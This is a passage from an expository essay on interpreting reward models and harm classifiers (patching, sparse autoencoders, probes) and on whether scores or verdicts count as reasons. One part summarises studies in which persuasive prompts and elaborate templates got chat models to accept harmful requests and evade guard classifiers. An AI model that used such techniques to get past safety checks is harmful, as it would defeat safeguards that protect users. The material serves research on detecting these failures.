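Nadaf then ranked all 64 components by the size of their contributions and by the size of their patching effects. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. Components with larger contributions therefore tended to have slightly smaller patching effects in Skywork, and the two were essentially unrelated in ArmoRM.

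Nadaf gives the same explanation as in the toy case, that parallel parts of the network compensate for a missing late component, but nothing later can recover what an early layer failed to pass on. This is probably part of the explanation, but the patching effects look suspiciously large. An effect of 30.3 points is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. If the swap had only replaced information about one response with information about the other, the score should have moved by roughly the gap between them. The first layer deals mostly with individual words, so copying its output between two differently worded answers may scramble the text and produce internal states that no real text would. Nadaf acknowledges that patching can do this, and the library includes a check that flags such states.

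Nadaf's causal test also used only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. Patching all the components for one pair took about 30 minutes, compared with about 10 seconds for attribution. The six correlations behind the two averages ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. Three pairs are enough to show that a component with a large contribution doesn't necessarily have a large effect, but too few to show which components generally matter.

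Nadaf's tests for biases used even fewer examples, between one and three pairs per bias. Based on two pairs, Skywork appeared to penalise confident wording and ArmoRM appeared to reward it. Nadaf describes these results as directional, but so few pairs may not be enough to establish even the direction of a bias.

Nadaf also looked for directions inside the models that correspond to concepts such as agreement, confidence and hedging. He derived each direction from contrasting texts and then added it to Skywork's internal state. All six directions raised the score, including those for confidence and hedging, which ought to be near opposites. The directions therefore probably share something more general than their names suggest.

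The experiment is also weaker evidence about cause and effect than it seems. For all six concepts, the rise in the score per unit added was 2.8 to 2.9 times the direction's cosine similarity to w, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. The dot product with w would produce the same pattern without any further processing by the network.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Knowing that the last MLP added 5.6 points doesn't tell anyone which property of the response earned them. A sparse autoencoder tries to divide the internal state into parts that people can name. It's a small network with two stages. The encoder turns a state h into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the state from the few that are active:

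h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each f is the strength of one feature in this text, each d is that feature's direction, and c is a constant vector. (A feature here is a pattern inside the model, not a property of the text.) Training makes the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original while allowing only a few active features. Taking the dot product with w gives each feature's share of the score:

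r ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·c + b

If a feature for emergency advice has a strength of 3 in answer A, and its direction has a dot product of 0.4 with w, it contributes 1.2 of the 2.1 points. The formula is approximate because the autoencoder never rebuilds h perfectly, and the missing part may also affect the score. If the autoencoder is on an earlier layer, the formula also leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature.

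In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems with a reward model called SARM. They trained an autoencoder on internal states from halfway through a Llama 3 language model, using only the last token of each sentence to capture what whole passages convey. They then discarded the later layers, attached a linear head to the autoencoder's features and trained the result on 80,000 comparisons. The score is exactly the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by its weight in the head. No later component can compensate for a missing feature, so a feature's contribution equals the effect of removing it.

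The version of SARM cut from an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary full-size Skywork model. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised one lowered the score to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features helped.

The researchers also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, and other scores hardly changed. Changing a weight can only affect texts in which the feature is active, so the test mainly shows that this feature is active in the right texts.

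In the largest SARM model, 192 of 65,536 features are active at a time. GPT-4o described each feature after reading passages that activated it, and its descriptions appear imprecise in the published examples. The passages for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions. Two of the three passages for "calculations and programming" contain a final answer in a box, so that feature may be responding to finished answers. The score is exactly the sum of the features' contributions, but someone who reads "ethical considerations: +0.3" could easily be misled about what raised it.

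### Do the features do what their labels say?

Two other studies test features by using them to change something. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons related to safety, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's internal states. They looked for features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses, using this score:

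s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is a feature's total strength over all the chosen responses, h⁻ is its total strength over all the rejected responses, and C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest ratings.

To test these features, they ranked the training comparisons by how much "safer" the features made the chosen response look. They reversed the labels of the top 5% and trained new reward models. For the smaller model, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Reversing a random 5% barely changed safety accuracy. Removing the 4% of comparisons that ranked lowest raised it to 94.2%.

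This is good evidence that the features can be used to pick out comparisons that teach a reward model about safety, but weaker evidence about how the original model computed its scores, because Shi and colleagues changed the training data and not the features inside the model. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet the feature was more active in the chosen responses. It might instead track discussion of harmful topics, including careful refusals that name the problem.

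In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting such as bold text and lists and one without. They selected ten features that were consistently more active in the formatted versions and set them to zero while six reward models scored new responses.

In the hardest part of the RM-Bench test, where the wrong response has better formatting than the right one, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. It fell by 5.1 points when the right response had better formatting, and by 1.0 point when both had the same formatting. One would expect this pattern if the features had encoded a preference for formatting. The researchers also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain states, without an autoencoder. Average accuracy fell to 48–60%, close to guessing, apparently because the difference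 also contained information about quality.

Sun, Yu and colleagues conclude that formatting features are concentrated in the first few layers. However, they searched only the first ten layers, because their autoencoders, which came from the base language model, reconstructed the reward models' later states poorly. Even in those ten layers, replacing a state with its reconstruction changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points before they removed any features.

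The same features can also play different roles in different reward models. Features found in a Skywork model raised the accuracy of another model, Tulu, from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hardest comparisons, but lowered its average accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%. Tulu may have used those features to measure whether a response was clear and well organised.

A feature can separate good responses from bad ones without representing what makes them good. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 maths solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. They ran these through Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, and trained an autoencoder on its internal states. A small set of features separated the two groups, scoring 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. This separation does not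 by itself show that the features represent good reasoning.

The controls pointed to a simpler explanation, which is that the features seem mostly to track whether the solution is complete. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, without access to the network, ranked a random good solution above a random bad one about 75% of the time on solutions it hadn't seen. Another classifier reached about 70% using each solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it had a boxed final answer. Ninety-nine percent of the good solutions had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones.

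The 0.79 is also inflated because Nagilla and colleagues chose the features for how well they separated these same solutions. With all 16,384 features, the figure was 0.005. The experiment was run only once, and the 70% figure varied a lot between subsets of the data. Still, the result agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that reward models judge mathematics largely by coherence and completeness. An autoencoder on a reward model could have the same problem with answer A if complete medical answers also tend to be accurate.

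### Harmfulness and refusal

The decomposition along w also works for guards such as ShieldGemma if w is replaced by the difference between the vocabulary rows for "Yes" and "No". But most research on harm inside language models studies chat models using linear detectors called probes, as *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* does. Training a probe finds a direction that separates harmful texts from harmless ones without changing the chat model.

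Chat models tend to refuse harmful requests, so a probe that seems to detect harm might instead be detecting a coming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether three chat models represent the two differently. It compares each model's internal state at the last token of the user's request with its state at the last of the fixed tokens that follow every request and mark the start of the assistant's turn.

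The informative cases were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The researchers calculated one average internal state for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which average each mistake was closer to. Accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful average at the first position, the end of the request, but closer to the accepted average at the second. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The internal states therefore seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the first position and mainly refusal at the second.

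Subtracting the averages gave a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. But adding either direction to the internal states for harmless requests could make a model refuse them, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions do different things.

The researchers therefore added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No". A direction that only promoted words of refusal couldn't make the model refuse requests and also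 answer "Certainly" to this question.

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that classifies a request by which average the model's internal states are closer to. On persuasive prompts that had got Qwen2 to accept harmful requests, the detector was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On prompts that hid the request in an elaborate template, Llama Guard 3 was right 91.4% of the time and the detector 53.5%. Fine-tuning a model on up to 400 examples of compliance made it accept harmful requests but barely changed the detector's measurements.

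The distinction matters when building a harm classifier from a chat model's internal states. If the model refuses the paracetamol question out of caution, a probe that tracks refusal would label the question harmful, while one that tracks harmfulness might not. These experiments cover only chat models, so they don't establish that a dedicated harm classifier or a reward model represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

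### When a direction deserves the name "harm"

If a probe detects harmful texts accurately, the model's internal states contain something that correlates with the label in the data, but the correlation may not hold in other data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models, each time using one set of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same sets, but caught only 0% to 43% of the requests in two other harmful sets.

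One probe, on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, had 99.4% accuracy but then caught none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test. Its harmful training examples came from a set of forbidden questions and its harmless ones from a set of instructions, so it may have learned to tell questions from instructions.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the sentence structure, so a request for bomb-making instructions became one about making bread. Probes trained with the original requests still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Most of the false alarms therefore came from the form of the request.

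A simple classifier based on word counts also did nearly as well as the probes on the original sets, which the researchers take as a sign that probes may rely on surface patterns. The bread examples are much better evidence for this, because the word-count result by itself shows only that the sets are easy to separate.

Causal effects show that the network uses a direction, but they don't show what the direction represents. The formatting features in *SteerRM*, for example, affect scores even though they don't represent quality. The test by Zhao and colleagues is stronger because harmfulness and refusal call for opposite answers to the added question. Even so, the harmfulness direction could partly represent alarming topics or a typical way of phrasing harmful requests, either of which might also make a model answer "Certainly".

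It's also useful to test whether a detector still works when the texts change. *OMNIGUARD*, by Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), uses a layer of Llama 3.3 in which a sentence and its translations have similar internal states. The researchers used 73 languages, 20 of them artificial ciphers. They trained a small classifier on that layer's states for half of the languages and tested it on all 73. Accuracy averaged 86% for the natural languages and 73% for the ciphers.

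A classifier that had only memorised English words couldn't do this. But translation preserves the topic and much of the form of a request, so a detector that confuses requests about bread with requests about bombs in English might do the same in Thai. OMNIGUARD's classifier also has two hidden layers, so its success doesn't identify a single direction for harm.

The most convincing test would separate harm from what usually accompanies it. The evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process. Zhao and colleagues tested their detector on requests from the same collection, using only those that the chat models had wrongly refused, and it classified 79% to 100% of them correctly. The difference might be because Wang and colleagues mainly used the last layer, while Zhao and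 colleagues averaged over all layers at the end of the request. Nobody has yet settled this by running both methods on the same requests.

To explain a particular harm score, a researcher would need evidence that a direction inside the classifier tracks harm when the usual cues are absent, and that the score depends on that direction. The researcher would also have to specify whose content rules define "harm." Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike across them. A single "harm" direction may therefore be an average over whichever categories were in the data.

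To test a direction on the paracetamol question, a researcher could write pairs of messages with the same drug, number of grams and sentence structure, one from a nurse checking a chart and the other from someone planning an overdose. If the direction's value hardly differed within each pair, it would be tracking the topic of overdose, whatever its label.

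## Whether a verdict of good or harmful is itself a reason

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. Answer A tells the user how to get emergency help, and that is a reason to send it. This reason exists even if nobody acts on it, unlike a motivating reason, which is the consideration someone acted on.

Considerations can count for or against an action, so a list of them doesn't settle what to do. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) distinguish contributory considerations, which each add something to the assessment of an action, from overall verdicts, which take everything relevant into account. They use a familiar example in which you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but could save a drowning child instead. Overall, you ought to save the child, but your promise still counts for something, which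 is why you would feel that you owed your friend an apology.

There are also reasons for and against sending answer A. It is accurate, answers the user's worry and gives emergency advice, but someone planning an overdose could use the dose. "The assistant should send answer A" is an overall verdict. An answer can be good in one respect or good overall. A reward score of 2.1 rates the whole response, so people naturally read it as an overall verdict. Is the goodness of answer A itself one of the reasons for sending it?

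### Scanlon's buck-passing account

One traditional view is that a thing's natural properties make it good, and its goodness then gives people a reason to want it. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon attributes this view to G. E. Moore and rejects it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his own account, goodness passes the buck, meaning the job of providing reasons, to the properties that make the thing good. Väyrynen, in *Resisting the Buck-Passing Account of Value*, divides the account into two theses:

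- **Positive thesis:** being good is having other properties that provide reasons to respond favourably, for example by choosing, admiring or recommending the thing.
- **Negative thesis:** the fact that something is good is not itself a reason to respond in those ways.

On the positive thesis, goodness is a property of having other properties, a bit like being qualified for a job. One person qualifies with a degree and another with a driving licence, but being qualified is not an extra qualification for either of them.

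Scanlon's example is a holiday resort. With one unstated assumption filled in, his argument runs:

1. A resort is good because of properties such as being pleasant.
2. The fact that it is pleasant is a reason to visit it or recommend it to a friend.
3. Properties like this completely explain the reasons for visiting or recommending it.
4. If goodness were a reason as well, it would have to be either a further reason or the only one.
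5. It isn't a further reason, because there is nothing left for it to explain.
6. It isn't the only reason, because things are good on very different grounds. A resort may be good because it is pleasant, and a medical discovery because it casts light on the causes of cancer.
7. So goodness is not a reason.

Heuer (2006), in *Explaining Reasons*, identifies the unstated assumption that goodness must be either a further reason or the only one. The appeal to variety can also be questioned. Väyrynen cites a reply by Philip Stratton-Lake and Brad Hooker, who point out that buck-passers don't have to believe in many kinds of good. If pleasure were the only thing that made anything good, all good things would share a single reason-giving property, but that property would be pleasure, so goodness still wouldn't provide the reason. The argument rests mainly on the claim that pleasantness and similar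 properties leave nothing for goodness to explain.

### Adding "and it is good"

Suikkanen, in *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, illustrates this claim with a list. Someone values a resort for its quiet hotel, sandy beaches, warm weather and restaurants. Once they have said all that, it makes little sense to add that they also value it because it is good. The same list for answer A would be:

- It gives the correct dose.
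- It answers the question the user is worried about.
- It explains how to get emergency help, even for someone who feels well.
- It is good.

The last line doesn't seem to add a reason. A developer who gave the answer one point per line would count the correct dose, the relevance and the emergency advice twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* illustrates the same mistake with a warm bath. The bath's being good is not a second reason to take it, in addition to its being pleasant.

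If "good" means good overall, the last line does contain some information, because it implies that the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse, which nothing else on the list mentions. But this verdict is the result of weighing the considerations, so counting it as another consideration would count them twice.

Heuer accepts that goodness is not a further reason, but argues that it can still be a reason. Suppose she wants to see Tom Stoppard's play *Jumpers* because it will be entertaining. More specifically, the play is funny, and more specifically still, its language is witty and it is sharp about a philosopher's vanities. Once she has mentioned the wit, "entertaining" is neither a further reason nor the only one. By Scanlon's test, neither "entertaining" nor "funny" would then be a reason, and even "witty" would fail if someone could describe the wit more precisely. Heuer thinks it more sensible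 to give up the test and accept that goodness can be a reason, described in very general terms.

Scanlon (2023), in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, replies that wit is a reason to see a play only because it helps to make the evening entertaining. An entertaining evening is a reason to go whether or not anyone adds that it makes the play a good one. Similarly, the emergency advice in answer A is a reason to send that answer because the advice could save a life, and the fact that it also makes the answer good adds nothing to this explanation.

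Scanlon offers this reply tentatively, but it seems right about these examples. The disagreement matters less for scoring than you might expect, because both philosophers would object to giving answer A an extra point for being good. Heuer's argument is about being good in some respect, and she leaves open whether being good overall provides reasons.

### Why the two theses are separate

Väyrynen shows that the negative thesis doesn't follow from the positive one, though buck-passers often assume it does. If the positive thesis is true, "answer A is good" means that answer A has features that give people reasons to choose it. That fact could itself be a reason to choose the answer, with all its force coming from those features, or it could be only a reason to believe that such reasons exist. The positive thesis is compatible with both, and the difference matters most when someone knows the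 verdict but not the features.

The positive thesis doesn't follow from the negative one either, an objection Väyrynen credits to Jonathan Dancy. One can agree that the features of answer A provide all the reasons for sending it, and that every good answer has such features, but still hold that being good is something other than having them. Väyrynen suggests that a thing's value may be what makes certain attitudes to it appropriate, and so explains why there are reasons for those attitudes. The list test would give the same result in that case, so although it supports the claim that goodness adds no reason, it can't establish what goodness is.

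Dancy also objects that reasons belong to someone, whereas a thing can be good without reference to a person. The emergency advice is a reason for the user to keep answer A and for the developer to send it, but perhaps not for a pharmacist to read it. If having reason-giving properties always involves an agent and being good does not, they can't be the same property. Suikkanen suggests repairing the account by saying that a good thing has properties that would normally give people reasons to value it, if any people were around. He includes "normally" because almost anything would be worth valuing in some special circumstances.

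That repair may work for goodness, but the objection also shows that a bare verdict of "good" doesn't specify who has a reason or what they have a reason to do. A reward model's score doesn't specify these either, since the model receives only a prompt and a response. It might give answer A a score of 2.1 whether the person reading the score was deciding about sending the answer, following it or publishing it on a health website.

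### Can neutral facts be reasons?

Scanlon originally wrote as though the properties that give reasons were natural ones, which science or plain description could capture. Heuer doubts that natural properties can give reasons on their own. In one of her examples, Bert leaves a party because it is almost midnight. The time explains his departure only because he has promised to be home by half past twelve.

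The number of grams in answer A seems to work in the same way. It counts in favour of the answer if a nurse needs it to check a chart, and against the answer if the reader is planning an overdose. Adding more neutral facts doesn't obviously help, because some further fact could always reverse the conclusion. For example, the "nurse" might be planning to poison a patient. In Heuer's view, evaluative properties such as cruelty don't have this problem, because an action's cruelty always counts against it. If an action turns out to be rough but medically necessary, it was never cruel.

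Heuer acknowledges that her argument generalises from examples. A buck-passer could reply that two situations can't differ in value unless they also differ in some neutral fact, so a complete enough description would settle whether the grams count for or against the answer. This reply is good in theory, but in practice nobody gives such a description when asked for a reason, and no reward model receives one. People are more likely to say the answer would keep someone safe, which already assumes that safety is worth having.

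If Heuer is right, "it gives the correct dose" needs to be reworded as something like "it gives the user information that will protect them". Adding "and it is good" to the reworded list of reasons still doesn't add another reason.

### Why "harmful" may be different

Scanlon no longer holds that only natural properties give reasons. In a 2002 reply to R. Jay Wallace, he accepted that more specific evaluative properties often do. In his 2023 paper, he gives the example of an unjust practice, whose injustice can be a reason to try to change it. He adds that he could not consistently have denied this, since his own moral theory relies on a normative property. According to that theory, there is strong reason not to do something if only principles that others could reasonably reject would permit it.

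"Bad" means only that something counts against an answer, while "harmful" also indicates roughly what, namely that someone would be worse off. Philosophers call concepts like "harmful" and "unjust" thick because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it.

Suppose someone lists three considerations against answer A: it states a number of grams, a person planning an overdose might read it, and it could harm that person. The possible harm adds something to the list because it explains why the other two matter. A number of grams counts against an answer only when someone could get hurt. By the reasoning Scanlon applied to the entertaining play, the harm is the ultimate reason against the answer. A true verdict of "harmful" can therefore be a reason against sending an answer in a way that a verdict of "bad" cannot.

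Väyrynen would question whether buck-passers can draw this line. He argues that "thick" and "thin" differ only in degree, while buck-passers need a difference in kind between properties that provide reasons and properties that only indicate that reasons exist. "Harmful" might split into a neutral part, such as damage to the liver, and a judgement that this is bad, in which case the liver damage would provide the reason. If the two parts can't be separated, "harmful" can itself provide reasons, but buck-passers still need to explain where on the scale from "harmful" to "bad" properties stop providing them.

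Suikkanen is more optimistic and points out that a buck-passer can treat kindness as a reason to admire an action, as long as the reason gets its force from more basic properties of the action. The same approach would suit "harmful", making harm a genuine reason against an answer without counting the liver damage twice, once as damage and again as harm.

A classifier's "harmful" label means that a text breaks the content rules, which it can do without hurting anyone. For example, a supportive reply can break Llama Guard's self-harm rule by omitting a link to health resources.

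On Scanlon's account of being good of a kind, to call something a good hammer is to judge it from a point of view, which he defines as a set of considerations treated as reasons. The judgement doesn't imply that they really are good reasons. Someone can be a good assassin even if nobody has any reason to hire them. Content rules can also define a point of view. A reply that breaks a rule is bad from that point of view, but this is a reason to block it only if there is some reason to follow the rule. There may well be such a reason, for example that the rule prevents harm in most cases or that the company promised its users it would apply it.

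### Reasons of the wrong kind

The positive thesis seems to imply that some worthless things are good. In an example the *Stanford Encyclopedia* article takes from Roger Crisp, a demon threatens to punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. You have an excellent reason to desire the mud, but it isn't good. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. Buck-passers have to exclude such reasons from their definition of goodness without relying on the idea of goodness itself.

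Annotators could also have reasons of the wrong kind. Suppose a company pays a bonus to annotators who agree with the majority. An annotator who expects the others to prefer answer B, the refusal, has a reason to choose it, although the bonus doesn't make the answer any better. The reward model is trained on this choice in the same way as on one based on quality.

The most popular solution, which uses a distinction drawn by Derek Parfit, counts only reasons that come from the attitude's object, not from the benefits of having the attitude. The annotator's bonus comes from the act of choosing B, so it doesn't count. But suppose the demon demands to be admired for making his threat. Making the threat is a property of the demon, so the reason seems to come from the object.

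Suikkanen describes two ways to deal with this. One is to count only reasons, such as the reason to avoid pain, that don't depend on some further reason. The other is to ask whether the demon would be worth admiring if he didn't care whether anyone admired him. The corresponding question for the annotator is which answer they would have reason to choose without the bonus.

Scanlon's solution is to start from the interests people have in things of a particular kind. If a demon tortures anyone who doesn't buy his firm's hammers, everyone has a reason to buy them, but this doesn't make them good hammers, because people want hammers for pounding nails. With answer A, the relevant interests would include learning the dose and staying safe, but not earning a bonus.

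This works well for hammers and probably for medical answers. Scanlon admits it may be less clear for other forms of goodness. It also requires someone to decide whose interests count. For a question about a dangerous dose, the interests of the user's family could count as well as the user's own.

### When goodness is a reason for someone else

Scanlon now accepts that something's being good of its kind is sometimes a reason in its own right. A carpenter has reason to choose a hammer because of its weight, balance and smooth handle, and the fact that it is a good hammer adds nothing. But a friend with no nails to pound might want to give the carpenter a present, and so need something the carpenter has reason to want. A good hammer is one with the properties a carpenter has reason to want, so the fact that a hammer is good is the right kind of reason for the friend to buy it.

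He makes a similar point about courage. A brave person responds to the danger and to what is at stake, and usually not to the value of being brave. Other people still have reason to admire that courage, and parents have reason to raise their children to be brave.

A company that runs a chat assistant is in much the same position as the carpenter's friend. It has reason to give users what they have reason to want, even though it isn't itself worried about how much paracetamol someone has taken. So the company's reason for sending answer A could be that it is a good answer to the user's question, while the user's reasons for relying on it are the correct dose and the emergency advice. This is an important exception to the negative thesis, and it covers the people most likely to use reward scores.

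### From goodness to a score

The features of answer A make it good or bad, and the score only predicts how annotators or other labellers would judge it. So even if the answer's goodness can be the company's reason, it doesn't follow that the score can be.

The score can therefore fail to match how good the answer is. If a typing error multiplied the dose in answer A by ten and the score stayed at 2.1, the company would no longer have good reason to send the answer. Zang and colleagues found that a random username after the question can lower the score, even though the answer is as good as before.

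This separation also means that Scanlon's argument doesn't transfer directly to scores. "It is good" repeats what is already on the list, but "it scores 2.1" adds a fact about a network's output. Counting the score as a reason to send the answer is therefore open to a different objection, which can be seen by comparing the score to a thermometer reading. A low reading is a reason to believe that the weather is cold, and the cold is a reason to wear a coat. If the thermometer is broken, there may be no reason to wear the coat. Similarly, a reward score bears on whether to send answer A through what it indicates about the answer.

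One possible exception is that people's preferences can matter in themselves. If the user would rather have answer A than a refusal, that preference is a reason to send A, not just evidence that A is accurate. But the score is a prediction about annotators, who may want something different from the user.

A score can also create a reason the way the demon does. If a company pays a team according to its assistant's average reward score, the team has a reason to choose high-scoring answers, however bad they are. That reason is real, but it is the wrong kind of reason to make the answers good.

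Harm scores are slightly different, because people reasonably take a probability of harm into account. A 62% chance that answer A would injure someone would be a strong reason not to send it. But a harm score of 0.62 doesn't measure the chance of an injury, which might be far lower or higher.

### One number and several reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik ask what kind of normative judgement a reward could express. They discuss rewards in reinforcement learning in general, meaning the numbers a system receives for its actions, and not specifically reward models trained on human comparisons. They conclude that a reward can't be a judgement of rightness, because rewards come in degrees, whereas an action is either right or wrong. The two remaining interpretations are that a reward could be an amount of goodness or a reason.

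If a reward is a reason, a positive number counts for an action and a negative number counts against it. Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with this. There are usually several reasons for and against the same action, but the system receives only one number. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it isn't obvious that they can always be added up.

If a reward is an amount of goodness, it can measure goodness in only one respect. Knoks and Slavkovik compare smoking a cigarette with going for a run. Smoking gives immediate pleasure but damages health, while running is uncomfortable but improves it. A single number for each activity would leave out this contrast.

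Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the considerations about answer A could be added. Its accuracy might contribute 1.4 and its emergency advice 1.6, while the risk of misuse subtracts 0.9, for a total of 2.1. A second answer with no emergency advice and no risk might also total 2.1, just from being accurate and clear. Only answer A gives the company a reason to look for a safer wording, because its risk still matters even though the benefits outweigh it. In the same way, the promise to a friend still matters after you have saved the child.

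The goodness interpretation fits a learned reward score even less well than it fits the rewards Knoks and Slavkovik consider. They treat a positive reward as good and a negative one as bad, but comparisons constrain only the gaps between scores, so zero has no special meaning for a reward model trained on them.

Using several reward functions helps with some of these problems. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a system by Rodriguez-Soto and others that has a separate reward for each value and satisfies the values in a fixed order. Each number can then stand for a different kind of reason. But one value always takes priority over another, even though their relative importance can vary from case to case. A child's life matters more than a dinner promise, but a serious promise could matter more than a small benefit to someone's welfare.

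ArmoRM doesn't rank its 19 objectives in a fixed order, because their weights depend on the prompt. A developer would learn more about what counts for and against answer A from the 19 values and their weights than from the final score, but each value would still be a prediction of how someone would rate the answer.

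## What a score justifies when nothing else is known

Suppose a company hides answers from its reviewers to protect users' privacy. A reviewer has to decide whether to release answer A, and she knows only that the harm classifier gave it 0.62 and flags anything above 0.5. For someone who has read the answer, the flag mostly repeats considerations they already have, but this reviewer has nothing else to go on. Does the flag give her a reason to block the answer?

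Väyrynen raises a similar question about someone who learns from testimony that a thing has reason-giving properties, but not which ones. As with a verdict of "good", what they learn could be only a reason to believe that there are reasons to favour the thing, or a derivative reason to favour it. The second reading fits the idea that someone who chooses the thing because of the testimony is acting for a reason.

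Either reading allows the reviewer to block answer A. But the person in Väyrynen's example knows that the properties exist, while the reviewer has only a report that could be false. If answer A breaks no rule and would harm nobody, there is nothing for a derivative reason to derive from, so calling the mistaken flag a reason requires a different account of what reasons are.

### Reasons as evidence

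The philosophers Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star claim in *Reasons as Evidence* (2009) that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if it is evidence that they ought to do it. If a reasonably accurate classifier flags answer A, the flag makes it more likely that the reviewer ought to block A, so it is a reason to block it. It remains a reason even if the classifier is wrong this time, because misleading evidence is still evidence.

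One of Kearns and Star's arguments starts from how people decide what to do. People consider reasons and often reach the right conclusion, which would be miraculous if reasons weren't evidence of what they ought to do. Conversely, if some evidence of what a person ought to do were not a reason, she could work out what she ought to do without being aware of any reason to do it. Kearns and Star find that implication unattractive. The reviewer seems to be in this position, so anyone who denies that her flag is a reason has to accept the implication.

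An obvious objection is that evidence often only points to the reason. A newspaper report that people are starving is evidence that you ought to give money to Oxfam, but surely your reason to give is the starvation, not the report. Kearns and Star reply that if the newspaper is very reliable, a reader who does nothing may be acting wrongly even if this report is false. They also argue that starvation itself only indicates that people are badly off, since it might be pleasant in some distant possible world, so a critic who rules out the report would have to rule out most ordinary reasons too. The first reply is better, because starvation in this world does hurt people, while a newspaper report about it doesn't.

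### What one flag is worth

On this account, the strength of a reason is the amount by which it raises the probability that you ought to do something. The first step for the reviewer is to work out how much a flag raises the probability that a text breaks the content rules. Suppose that 10% of texts do, and that the classifier flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. For 1,000 texts, the numbers are:

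| Texts | Break the rules | Don't | Share that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Flagged by one classifier | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Flagged by two independent classifiers | 64 | 2.25 | 97% |
| Flagged by two, where the second always repeats the first | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Flagged by two, where the second repeats the first half the time | 72 | 23.6 | 75% |

This calculation is quicker with odds. Before the flag, the odds that a text breaks the rules are 1 to 9. A flag is 16 times as likely for a text that breaks them as for one that doesn't (0.80/0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 16, giving 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. A second independent flag multiplies the odds by 16 again, giving 256 to 9, or about 97%. The starting odds matter a lot, because if only 1% of texts broke the rules, one flag would raise the probability to just 14%.

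"Independent" here means that once you know whether a text breaks the rules, the first classifier's result doesn't help you predict the second's. Such independence may be rare, because two classifiers trained on the same labels, or built on the same language model, will probably make some of the same mistakes. Christian and colleagues found that reward models agreed with each other much more than with people, so agreement between models can be weak evidence that either is right.

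Kearns and Star give a good example of evidence that isn't independent. You tell someone that your name is John, and a moment later they call you John. A bystander who has never met you now has evidence of your name, but you don't have any new evidence. Similarly, suppose a colleague has already noticed a dangerous dose in answer A. If the classifier flagged the answer because of that dose, the colleague learns very little from the flag, though the reviewer may learn a lot.

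The 64% is an average over all flagged texts. Since the reviewer can see the score of 0.62, she should use 62% instead if the score is well calibrated on her company's texts.

She might also learn something about the classifier. Suppose answer A is in Welsh, and the classifier flags 80% of Welsh texts whether or not they break the rules. The flag then multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability returns to 10%, even though she has learned nothing in the answer's favour.

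The philosopher John Broome used an example like this to argue that weighing reasons can't be the same as weighing evidence. One professor's book says everyone ought to eat cabbage, and another professor says the first one's experiments are flawed. The criticism weakens the evidence, but it isn't a reason not to eat cabbage, and Broome assumes that reasons for an action are weighed only against reasons not to do it. Kearns and Star (2013), in *Weighing Reasons*, reject this assumption. If Stephen is in pain, Daniel has a reason to give him painkillers. If Stephen doesn't mind the pain, that weighs against Daniel's reason, but it isn't a reason to withhold the pills. The Welsh example supports their reply.

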